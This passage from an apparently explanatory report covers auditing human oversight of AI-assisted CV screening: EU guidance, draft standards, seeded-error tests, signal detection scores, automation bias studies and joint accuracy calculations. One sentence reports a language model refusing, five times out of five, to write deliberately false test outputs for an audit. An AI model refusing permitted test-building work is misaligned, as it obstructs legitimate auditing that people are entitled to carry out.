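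Instructions can create a similar conflict. In an example from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a company that assesses insurance claims tells its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research service on 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. A signed code of ethics is therefore poor evidence of fitting intentions if the company ranks recruiters by speed.

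The AI Act offers little guidance on this condition. Sterz and colleagues explain that the law focuses on people's actions rather than their motives. An auditor who worked only from Articles 14 and 26 could leave out incentives altogether.

### Whether to assess overseers' character

Levitina wants organisations to assess the people who oversee AI systems. She argues that deployers have no explicit duty to show that their overseers are competent, so the AI Act's requirements "risk existing only on paper". She proposes that the impact assessments required by data protection law and the Act include detailed job descriptions, periodic assessments of overseers and checks on the reasons overseers give for their decisions. She also wants overseers to act with integrity, prudence, impartiality, sound moral judgement and benevolence.

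One reason to consider an overseer's character is that a capable overseer may intend harm. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer who deliberately rejects highly ranked applicants of colour to a university. This person could have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires, which would only make the harm worse.

It is much harder to say how an auditor would find such a person. Benevolence has no agreed measure, and anyone applying for the job can guess the right answers to a questionnaire. A company would also struggle to justify collecting data about employees' morals when data about their decisions would serve the purpose better. If a recruiter overrides an "invite" recommendation far more often for minority applicants than colleagues do with similar applications, the company has to act whatever the motive.

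Judging character can also draw attention away from the employer. The EDPS stresses that deadlines, costs and profit targets often shape an overseer's intentions, and compares blaming the overseer with calling an air crash "pilot error" when poor training or a badly designed cockpit contributed to it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that several organisations responding to the Dutch consultation asked how to prevent responsibility for the whole decision process from falling on the person who reviews the output.

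An oversight audit should therefore assess competence, conduct and conflicts of interest, but not character. Levitina also recommends that employers provide anonymous channels for reporting faults and protect workers from retaliation when they challenge the system. An auditor can check whether these measures exist and whether anyone has used them.

### What the official guidance covers

None of the three official documents is a binding standard for oversight, and each has a different purpose. The Dutch authority published its final version on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). An auditor should check any question taken from the March draft against that version.

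| Guidance | Purpose | Most useful for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESIA, December 2025 | Help with Article 14 of the AI Act | Training, logs and documents to request | Predates the amendments of July 2026 |
| EDPS, September 2025 | Practical advice on overseeing automated decisions, with no legal interpretation | Working conditions, culture and examples of failure | Concentrates on oversight in real time |
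| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, draft of March 2025 | Help in deciding when human involvement is meaningful under the GDPR | Interview questions | Sets no thresholds and is expressly not a checklist |

AESIA recommends that the log record both the action the system proposed and the one the person finally took. This would fill the gap that Article 12 leaves for most systems. AESIA also proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately gives some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see how people respond. It would allow this only in a test environment, because in live use the wrong outputs could lead to real errors.

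The Spanish guide ends with a list of 32 documents for providers and deployers to prepare. Twenty-seven are manuals or statements of requirements, and none of the 32 records how well an overseer performed. A company could therefore prepare all 32 documents before its first recruiter had reviewed an application.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns that detailed questions about human involvement can distract from the possibility that the decision itself is unethical, or that nobody should be using an algorithm to make it. This warning applies to every oversight audit, and good working conditions for the overseers would not solve either problem.

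### The draft standards

The European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is therefore mainly for providers, and a deployer such as the hiring company would encounter it mostly through the provider's instructions. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October.

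The contents page of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In recruitment, these could mean rereading a sample of last week's rejections, responding to a warning about an unusual CV, and watching the system as it works. Other headings include "Review of oversight assignments", "Overload and conflict" and "Testing for automation bias".

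It is not possible to tell from headings alone what an organisation would have to do. A clause on testing for automation bias, for example, could require anything from a questionnaire to a controlled experiment. Anyone planning an audit should read the full draft, which DIN sells from €105.20, and check whether a later version has replaced it. AESIA's guide still refers to prEN 18229-1, whose title at the time included human oversight, so auditors who follow that reference should also look for Part 3.

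A separate international project, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on the human oversight of AI systems. Germany opened the draft international standard for comment until 16 February 2026 (DIN, *Information technology*, 2025). Even after publication, following it would not by itself give a provider the presumption of conformity, because it is not a harmonised European standard.

### What a checklist can and cannot establish

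An auditor could turn the four conditions into a checklist. Different auditors can apply it in the same way, and it quickly exposes basic failures, such as a missing override function, without an experiment. Langer and colleagues also point out that legal uncertainty weighs most heavily on small businesses, which may have no compliance department, and a clear checklist would at least give them a place to start.

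A longer list would still be incomplete. Langer and colleagues note that requirements could be added indefinitely, such as specific skills for each type of overseer or a maximum duration for each oversight task. Some important items are also hard to answer with a yes or no. For example, an auditor can confirm that a recruiter attended a session on automation bias, but not that the recruiter remains aware of it when busy.

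The same person also has to meet all the conditions at the same time. Suppose the head of recruitment has the authority to override the system, a data analyst understands its errors, and a trainee has time to read the CVs. The company could truthfully report that its staff have authority, knowledge and time, yet no one there could reliably catch a wrong rejection.

A failed checklist item is much stronger evidence than a passed one. If recruiters cannot change the outcome, their oversight does not work, and the auditor can report this without further tests. If every item passes, the oversight may still fail. Langer and colleagues propose a compromise, an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt, but it may not reveal this failure. When every item passes, no doubt is visible, so a company with excellent paperwork and inattentive recruiters might never have to test its recruiters.

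## Testing whether overseers catch the system's errors

Good working conditions make it possible for recruiters to catch errors, but an auditor has to examine their decisions to find out whether they do. The EDPS calls oversight effective if it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Measuring this requires cases for which somebody knows the right answer, and an auditor can obtain them by three methods:

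| Method | Main cost | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind re-review of logged decisions | Experts' time, about 147 hours for 1,000 applications | How many errors recruiters corrected and added in real work | Whether the recommendation caused their mistakes |
| Seeded cases | Preparing realistic cases and keeping them out of the hiring process | Whether recruiters catch known errors on an ordinary day | How often such errors occur |
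| Controlled experiment | A specialist's time and recruiters' time away from work | Whether the advice or the screen causes missed errors | Whether recruiters behave the same way in their normal work |

### Re-reviewing past decisions

In a blind re-review, a panel of experienced recruiters judges each application without seeing the system's recommendation or the original decision. If the system audit covered the same applications, the auditor can reuse the reference judgements from that audit. Otherwise, the panel would need new judgements. If two experts each spent four minutes on every one of 1,000 applications, and a third spent four minutes on each of the 200 they disagreed about, the work would take 8,800 minutes, or about 147 hours.

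Reviewing a sample takes less work, but the sample must include recommendations that the recruiters accepted, or the panel will miss every error they let through. In the worked example, recruiters overrode 91 of the 1,000 recommendations and accepted 909. The panel could review all 91 overrides and a random 300 of the acceptances, then multiply the number of errors found among those 300 by 909 ÷ 300. It would expect to find about 29 errors in the 300, and so estimate that the recruiters missed 88 in total.

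Re-review can't influence the recruiters' decisions because they have already made them. But it doesn't show what they would have decided without the recommendation, or whether they read the CV. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes a test in which candidates submit their work, lose access to the AI and answer questions about what they submitted. An answer is right if it describes the work correctly, even if the work itself is wrong. An auditor could similarly close the CV just after a decision and ask the recruiter what experience the applicant had. A recruiter who can't answer about several applications in a row has probably not been reading the CVs.

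### Planting errors in ordinary work

A *seeded case* is a test case with a known right answer, placed among an overseer's ordinary work. Airports have long used seeded cases to test the screeners who inspect X-ray images of baggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that real bombs and guns are too rare to measure a screener's performance. Many airports therefore use software that adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Some airports require screeners who detect too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The UK's Department for Transport publishes a list of approved image libraries.

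There is good evidence that these tests measure a real skill. In a 2025 study listed by the research centre CASRA, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners over four years. Performance on the test images predicted performance in covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners needed to see about 100 test images before their score was reasonably reliable.

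For CV screening, the auditor can write fictitious applications, let the system process them and then replace some correct recommendations with wrong ones. Ordinary code should make the change, because a language model may refuse to. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reports that a model instructed to state a falsehood refused all five times. The auditor must also withdraw the fictitious applicants before anyone draws up a shortlist, because they could take a real person's place on it.

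Two tests of AI reviewers of scientific papers offer lessons for designing seeded cases. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used one clean copy of each paper to reveal false alarms, and three copies with planted errors that ranged from subtle to blatant. Each altered copy contained only a few errors, to resemble a real paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the first planted errors were so basic that the AI models found them too easily for the test to be useful. Making better ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. As a subtle error in recruitment, the system's summary might omit an applicant's driving licence when the job requires one, and a recruiter would notice the omission only by reading the CV.

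The recruiter must have some way of noticing the error. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether overseers have access to the cues to a problem and whether they detect them. If the screen hides the CV, a missed licence is a fault in the screen and is not evidence of the recruiter's inattention.

### Running an experiment

In a controlled experiment, the auditor could randomly assign recruiters to see the same CV with a correct recommendation, a wrong one or none. If those who see "reject" turn the applicant down more often than those who see no recommendation, the recommendation caused the difference. The auditor can use the same method to compare two screen designs, or light and heavy caseloads.

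Experiments need more cases than managers usually expect. Suppose recruiters catch 30% of errors with the current screen and 50% with a new one. The auditor would need about 90 planted errors for each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if a few recruiters made all the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. Langer and colleagues add that reliable conclusions often require several studies. A small company would do better to choose its screen based on published research and use planted errors to check its own recruiters.

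### Error detection as signal detection

Whichever method supplies the right answers, the auditor has to score the recruiters. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using *signal detection theory*, which describes how people make decisions on imperfect evidence. The overseer has to tell wrong outputs from right ones. A wrong recommendation is the signal, and the overseer reports detecting it by overriding the recommendation.

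Each application gives a recruiter some impression that the recommendation is wrong. The impression is stronger on average when the recommendation really is wrong, but some wrong recommendations look plausible and some right ones look odd. Recruiters override when the impression is strong enough to pass their personal threshold. In the worked example, this produces four kinds of result:

| | Recommendation wrong | Recommendation right |
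|---|---|---|
| Recruiter overrides | 32 hits | 59 false alarms |
| Recruiter accepts | 88 misses | 821 correct acceptances |
| Total | 120 | 880 |

The *hit rate* H is 32 ÷ 120 = 27%, and the *false-alarm rate* F is 59 ÷ 880 = 6.7%. From these, the auditor can calculate how well recruiters distinguish wrong recommendations from right ones (*sensitivity*, or d′) and how much evidence they require before overriding (the *criterion*, or c):

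d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. In Excel, the function is NORM.S.INV. Here Z(H) is −0.62 and Z(F) is −1.50, so d′ is about 0.88 and c about 1.06. A d′ of zero would mean recruiters were as likely to override a right recommendation as a wrong one. A positive c means they lean towards accepting the system's recommendations.

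Low sensitivity and a very high criterion may need different remedies. Recruiters with low sensitivity cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, so they may need more information, training or time. Recruiters with good sensitivity but a very high criterion may have doubts and keep quiet, perhaps because every override requires a long explanation.

A high criterion can be reasonable, since most recommendations are right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula for the best threshold. If a missed error and a mistaken override do equal harm, the best threshold in the example is 880 ÷ 120 = 7.3. Recruiters should then override only when their evidence is at least 7.3 times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right. Their actual threshold, e^(d′ × c), is about 2.5, so by this standard they override too readily. This explains why only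 32 of their 91 overrides (35%) were correct. But if a missed error did about three times as much harm as a mistaken override, their threshold would be roughly right. The company therefore has to decide how harmful each kind of mistake is before it can say whether recruiters override too much.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and point out that testing for unfairness requires a standard of fairness. To test whether an overseer catches breaches of individual fairness, the auditor can plant a pair of similar CVs with different recommendations. Breaches of group fairness aren't visible in single applications, so the auditor should test whether the systemic overseer catches them.

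The formulas assume bell-shaped distributions, which may not fit real data. Hofer and Schwaninger found systematic deviations among X-ray screeners and recommended reporting another measure, A′, as well as d′. They advised against relying on the hit rate alone. Very small tests can also easily produce rates of 0% or 100%, for which Z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of cases, so a recruiter who catches all ten planted errors has a hit rate of 10.5 ÷ 11 = 95%. The auditor corrects the false-alarm rate in the same way.

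### What the override rate conceals

The hiring company's log shows an override rate of 9.1%. Recruiters who overrode 91 recommendations at random would have the same rate, but they would catch only about 11 of the 120 errors and reverse about 80 correct recommendations. Perfectly accurate recruiters who made 91 overrides would catch 91 errors and reverse no correct recommendations. An auditor can't use the rate alone to tell these recruiters from each other or from the real ones.

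Separate override rates for the two groups of applicants are hardly more informative. Recruiters overrode 8.5% of recommendations for group A and 10% for group B. They caught 30% of the errors in group A and 23% in group B, with false-alarm rates of 6% and 8%. An auditor could look at all these figures and conclude that recruiters treated the groups much alike. The difference appears only when rejections and invitations are counted separately:

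| Recommendation | Group | Wrong ones reversed | Right ones reversed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | A | 15 of 30 (50%) | 27 of 270 (10%) | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Reject | B | 4 of 40 (10%) | 2 of 180 (1%) | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Invite | A | 3 of 30 (10%) | 6 of 270 (2%) | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Invite | B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 24 of 160 (15%) | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Recruiters overturned half of the system's rejections of qualified applicants in group A, but only a tenth of those in group B. They also withdrew invitations from 24 qualified people in group B and only six in group A, although group A had more qualified people. These differences don't show in the combined figures because recruiters caught many wrong rejections in group A and many wrong invitations in group B.

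The last two columns help explain the pattern. Sensitivity differs somewhat between the rows, but chance could account for much of that because each row has so few errors. The criterion varies far more. Recruiters need little evidence to change a decision in favour of someone in group A or against someone in group B, and much more to do the opposite, so general training in spotting errors probably would not solve the problem.

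The gap in rescued applicants is unlikely to be due to chance. The test used earlier to compare the system's error rates gives z = 3.7, well above the conventional threshold of 1.96. The figures don't show why recruiters behave this way, but possible reasons include prejudice and unfamiliarity with foreign degrees. The auditor should read the CVs of the 24 people in group B who lost their invitations and ask the recruiters about those decisions.

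### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the auditor plants 50 errors and the recruiters catch 40. The measured hit rate is 80%, but another 50 cases would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a measured rate p from n cases, the *Wilson interval* is:

[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

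If recruiters catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 67% to 89%. If the company had decided in advance that recruiters must catch at least 75%, this test could not show whether they do. With 160 of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%, which still includes 75%. An auditor should therefore calculate the interval for a plausible result before the test and plant more errors if it would be too wide to show whether recruiters meet the threshold.

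The precision of the hit rate depends on the number of errors, not the number of applications. If the system was wrong in ten of 1,000 re-reviewed decisions, only those ten can be used to measure the hit rate. The interval also assumes that the cases are independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if three recruiters handled all 50.

### What experiments have found

An accurate system does not guarantee accurate overseers, as tests of staff who check face-recognition matches have shown. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used a system that screens passport applications for fraud. It displayed a list of similar faces, and participants decided whether the applicant was among them. They made errors in more than half of the cases involving adults. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, while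 specially trained facial examiners did better by about 20 percentage points. Experience on the job is therefore weak evidence of competence if nobody tells staff when they are wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists categorize 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were correct 82% and 45% of the time, so even they miscategorized most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

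#### Biased advice in CV screening

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington ran the experiment closest to the worked example, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited members of the public online and analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 of them. In each, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four applicants were qualified, of whom two appeared to be white and two appeared to be Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded any scenario in which a participant chose that person.

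Since participants could choose only three people, they usually had to favour one group. Without advice, they favoured white applicants for high-status jobs about 49% of the time. When the simulated AI recommended only white applicants, the figure rose to 90%, and when it recommended only the other group, it fell to 9%. Participants also reproduced milder bias, based on that of real language models, almost unchanged. For high-status jobs, for instance, they favoured white applicants 75% of the time when the AI did so 74% of the time. Even some participants who called the advice poor made noticeably different choices after seeing it.

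A test that plants individual errors would miss this bias, because all four main applicants were qualified. To detect it, an auditor has to vary the advice across many similar applications and compare whom recruiters choose. There is also reason to be cautious about training. In the study, taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand appeared to shift choices by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

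The participants were not professional recruiters and had no stake in the result, so the 90% is not a forecast for the hiring company. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that, on a real recruitment platform, human recruiters produced lists that were fairer to women and men than those from the AI alone. Lists became fairer when people deliberated more. The Washington participants had only four minutes to deliberate over five CVs, which may explain part of the difference.

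#### Overseeing a system that is getting worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether 48 physicians and final-year medical students would notice an AI malfunctioning. Participants classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal after learning that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0% of each following ten. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked about changes.

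Half of the participants had to record their own judgement before they saw the AI's. Their unaided judgements did not get worse, but many changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Recording a first judgement is therefore not a reliable safeguard, although it gives an auditor good evidence of what the advice changed. The study's limits include a fixed order of blocks and a final block in which sound and picture deliberately did not match.

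An auditor can test whether recruiters notice a sudden decline in the system's performance by planting some of the errors close together and seeing whether anyone reports a problem. Errors spread evenly over several months would not test this. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such a malfunction, because they can monitor the totals.

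#### Which errors people leave uncorrected

People don't correct all kinds of error equally. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The page marked each answer as right or wrong, so teachers could work out the fair grade, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told each teacher at random that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an AI. When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were 22% further from the fair grade if they believed it came from an AI rather than a colleague. When it was too generous, the source made no significant difference.

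If recruiters behave similarly, they will be worst at correcting wrong rejections, which do the most harm to applicants. A test in which the only planted errors were wrong invitations could make recruiters look much better at correcting errors than they are.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI when doing so took extra work. Overriding the system in seeded cases should therefore take as many clicks and as much explanation as it normally does.

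The design of a screen can also change how much evidence people require without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles that asked them to decide whether a theme was present. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others explored the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people with no AI. The tool without recommendations did not have this effect, but people took about 49 seconds per puzzle with it, compared with 29 for plain recommendations. Knowledge of the task improved people's ability to tell whether a theme was present (their sensitivity) but did not prevent recommendations from lowering the amount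 of evidence they required (their criterion). Word puzzles are very different from recruitment, so the finding is mainly a reason to report the criterion as well as accuracy when comparing screens.

#### Measuring automation bias, not agreement

Researchers measure automation bias in different ways, so their percentages are often not comparable. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, used the rate at which participants agreed with the AI. This measure counts people as biased even when they were right to accept the AI's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares military cadets with the general public, counted only people who first gave their own answer and then changed it to follow wrong advice. This is much better evidence of the AI's influence, but it still misses *errors of omission*, in which people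 overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

A strict measure of automation bias can also show how large the problem is. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that AI advice improved performance overall, while automation bias, strictly defined, occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though the small number of cases may have hidden an effect.

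Asking people how well they checked cannot replace any of these measures. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code, sometimes with defects that produced no visible failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. An auditor can tell these failures apart by watching what recruiters check, but not from a hit rate alone.

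Companies can reduce the problem by warning people about AI errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. The hiring company could test this cheaply by warning half of its recruiters and giving all of them the same planted errors.

### How tests of overseers go wrong

**Staff recognise the tests.** Riz à Porta and colleagues cite interviews and observations in which baggage screeners recognised some test images because they looked artificial. Recruiters may likewise notice an invented employer or a CV they have seen before. Suppose they recognise 20 of 50 planted errors and catch all of those, but catch only 20 of the other 30. The measured hit rate is 80%, but they catch only 67% of the errors they do not recognise as tests. The auditor should write new cases for each test and afterwards ask recruiters which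 applications they thought were fake.

**Errors are rare.** If a system is wrong once in 100 cases, a re-review needs about 5,000 decisions to find 50 errors. Planting errors among the cases solves this problem, but people who meet many errors become more suspicious. If half of the cases in a test contained errors, the best threshold in the worked example would fall from 7.3 to 1, and sensible recruiters would override the system far more often than they normally do. The auditor should therefore plant errors infrequently and accept a longer test. If one in every 50 applications contains a planted error, a recruiter who reviews 100 a day meets two daily. A team of 20 would provide 50 results in two days, but reaching 100 for each recruiter would take ten weeks.

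A short test can also miss the effects of fatigue. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the EU lets baggage screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over longer periods. Recruiters have no such limit, so the planted errors should be spread across the whole working day.

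**Experts dispute the right answer.** Whether a suitcase contains a gun is a matter of fact, but two good recruiters can disagree about a CV. Laux and Ruschemeier consider automation bias hard to prove in law, partly because the unbiased right answer is often difficult or even impossible to identify. The panel's mistakes distort the results especially when the system's errors are rare. If the panel in the worked example wrongly marked 5% of the 880 right recommendations as errors, the auditor would count 164 errors instead of 120. The recruiters' measured hit rate would fall from 27% to about 21%, although they had done nothing differently. Using only cases on which the whole panel agrees avoids this but makes the test easier than real work. The auditor should report results for agreed and disputed cases separately.

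**Managers turn the results into targets.** A company that finds a hit rate of 27% may tell recruiters to override more. If they override more readily until they catch half of the errors, but get no better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, they would correct 60 errors and reverse about 168 right recommendations. The share of overrides that are correct would fall from 35% to 26%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* observes that scoring only hits rewards suspicion, and scoring speed rewards people who copy the AI's output without reading it. If the company wants a target at all, it should count false alarms as well as hits, and count wrong rejections separately from wrong invitations.

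## Measuring the decisions that system and overseer produce together

Neither audit measures the decisions that the system and the recruiters produce together, which are the ones applicants receive. To measure them, an auditor needs the reference judgement, the system's recommendation and the final decision for each application. In the worked example, the panel and the hiring company's log supply all three for the 1,000 applications.

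### The worked example after review

The system recommended inviting 300 of the 600 applicants in group A and 180 of the 400 in group B. In group A, recruiters withdrew nine of those invitations and added 42, so 333 people received one. In group B, they withdrew 34 and added six, which left 152. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if the recruiters had reversed half of the wrong rejections in each group and made no other overrides.

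| | System alone | After the actual review | Half of wrong rejections reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited, group A | 300 (50%) | 333 (55.5%) | 315 (52.5%) |
| Invited, group B | 180 (45%) | 152 (38%) | 200 (50%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| False negative rate, A | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| False negative rate, B | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| False positive rate, A | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| False positive rate, B | 10% | 6% | 10% |
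| Accuracy | 88% | 85.3% | 91.5% |

The recruiters' review made the decisions less accurate and less equal. The gap in selection rates between the groups could easily have been due to chance before the review (z = 1.5), but almost certainly was not afterwards (z = 5.4). After the review, a qualified applicant in group B was more than four times as likely to be rejected as one in group A.

The change in accuracy depends only on the overrides:

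joint accuracy = system accuracy + (correct overrides − mistaken overrides) ÷ all cases

The combined accuracy of system and overseer is 88% + (32 − 59) ÷ 1,000 = 85.3%. Oversight raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct, and here only 32 of the 91 (35%) were. Because both accuracy figures cover the same applications, the auditor can test whether the difference is due to chance by comparing the numbers of incorrect and correct overrides: (59 − 32) ÷ √(59 + 32) = 2.8, which is above the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

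The imaginary recruiters in the last column catch 35 of the system's 120 errors, or 29%, while the real ones caught 27%. An auditor who reported only the hit rate would rate the two teams about equally, although one raises accuracy by 3.5 percentage points and the other lowers it by 2.7.

### Why passing both audits does not settle the outcome

Two small inequalities can combine into a larger one. Suppose the system's rejections were final and recruiters could only turn down people it had recommended. The system recommends 50% of group A and 44% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.88. Recruiters then invite 90% of the recommended people in group A and 80% of those in group B, a ratio of 0.89. Both ratios are above 0.80, but the joint ratio is 0.78, because 45% of group A and only 35.2% of group B are invited. The ratios multiply when one selection follows another in this way.

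Combined accuracy is harder to predict from separate results, because it depends on which cases each side gets wrong. Recruiters who judge 85% of CVs correctly on their own could add a great deal if they are good at judging the 12% that the system gets wrong, but they will add nothing if they get the same CVs wrong. Recruiters may also judge a CV differently once they have seen a recommendation, so their unaided accuracy is a poor guide to what they will do when they use the system.

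### Comparing the system, the people and the two together

The table still lacks a figure for people alone. The auditor can get one by hiding the recommendation for a random share of applications and having recruiters decide those unaided. Suppose they are right 83% of the time. The recruiters and the system together, at 85.3%, are then more accurate than the recruiters alone, which helps the company decide whether the system is worth having. They are also less accurate than the system alone, so the review, as currently organised, lowers accuracy.

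The company may still have good reasons to keep the review. The AI Act will require human oversight of the system, and accuracy is only one purpose of that oversight. *Better Together?*, the legal study by Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, names two others: having a person who can be held accountable, and taking account of individual circumstances. An applicant whose CV shows a two-year gap because of an illness may need a reader who can ask about it. But a company that keeps the review for these reasons should know how much harm it does and to which applicants.

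Differences between people alone and people with the system are usually small, so the test needs many cases. The auditor would need about 4,000 applications with the recommendation and 4,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 83% and 85.3%. A small employer could test for a larger difference or pool its results with other customers of the same software firm.

Researchers compared people alone, AI alone and the two together many times before the current generation of AI. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was more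 accurate. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, AI advice improved performance overall, but physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' study became less accurate as the AI malfunctioned. The older average therefore doesn't predict the result in a particular workplace. The pattern behind that average matters more, because systems have improved a great deal since 2023. If the pattern still holds, human review becomes more likely to lower accuracy as systems improve, unless the reviewers know something the system doesn't.

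### When nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done

The reference judgement in the example is a panel's opinion of a CV. A company may prefer to know who would have done well in the job, but it can observe this only for the people it hired. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see.

Ignoring rejected applicants can make a bad process look good. After the recruiters' review, 92% of the invited applicants in group B are qualified, compared with 84% in group A. If the company followed up only invited applicants, it might conclude that its process worked better for group B, even though it had rejected 60 of that group's 200 qualified applicants.

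*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial solution, which is to randomize whether the decision-maker sees the system's recommendation in each case. A person still makes every decision, so the method can be used even where the law forbids leaving decisions to a machine.

An invented example from hiring shows how it works. A company randomly divides 2,000 applications into two halves:

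| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hired and did well | 70 | 60 |
| Hired and did badly | 30 | 40 |
| Suitable but rejected | S − 70 | S − 60 |

Nobody knows S, the number of suitable people in each half, but random allocation makes it about the same in both. The recommendation therefore saved about ten suitable people from rejection, whatever S is. It also prevented ten bad hires, so the total number of errors fell by 20 per 1,000, or two percentage points. In general:

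change in error rate = change in share of bad hires − change in share of good hires

The error rates remain unknown. If the company considers missing a suitable applicant twice as harmful as making a bad hire, it can double the second term.

The method assumes that chance determines who sees the recommendation and that every case could have fallen into either half. The recommendation must also affect the outcome only through the decision. If managers gave a new employee better training because they knew about that person's high score, the comparison would be misleading. Ben-Michael and colleagues also assume that seeing the recommendation in one case does not affect decisions in others.

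That last assumption is doubtful in recruitment. Recruiters may learn from the recommendations they see, and if there are only ten interview slots, inviting one person means turning down another. The auditor could reduce the second problem by randomising whole vacancies instead of single applications, but would then need more vacancies.

Comparing people's decisions with those the system would make alone is harder, because if a recruiter rejects someone the system would have hired, no one learns how that person would have done in the job. The auditor can still calculate the best and worst results the system could have had, given the data, and the range between them is narrow if recruiters and the system usually agree. The same method works for any algorithm that can be run on the old cases, including one that nobody used at the time.

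There are other ways to learn about rejected people. Some researchers study cases assigned at random to strict and lenient decision-makers. The lenient ones accept some people whom the strict ones would have rejected, so researchers can see what happens to them. The hiring company could also interview a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject. An interview takes an hour or two, so this is far more practical in recruitment than in lending, for example.

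### The court experiment in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature alone or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

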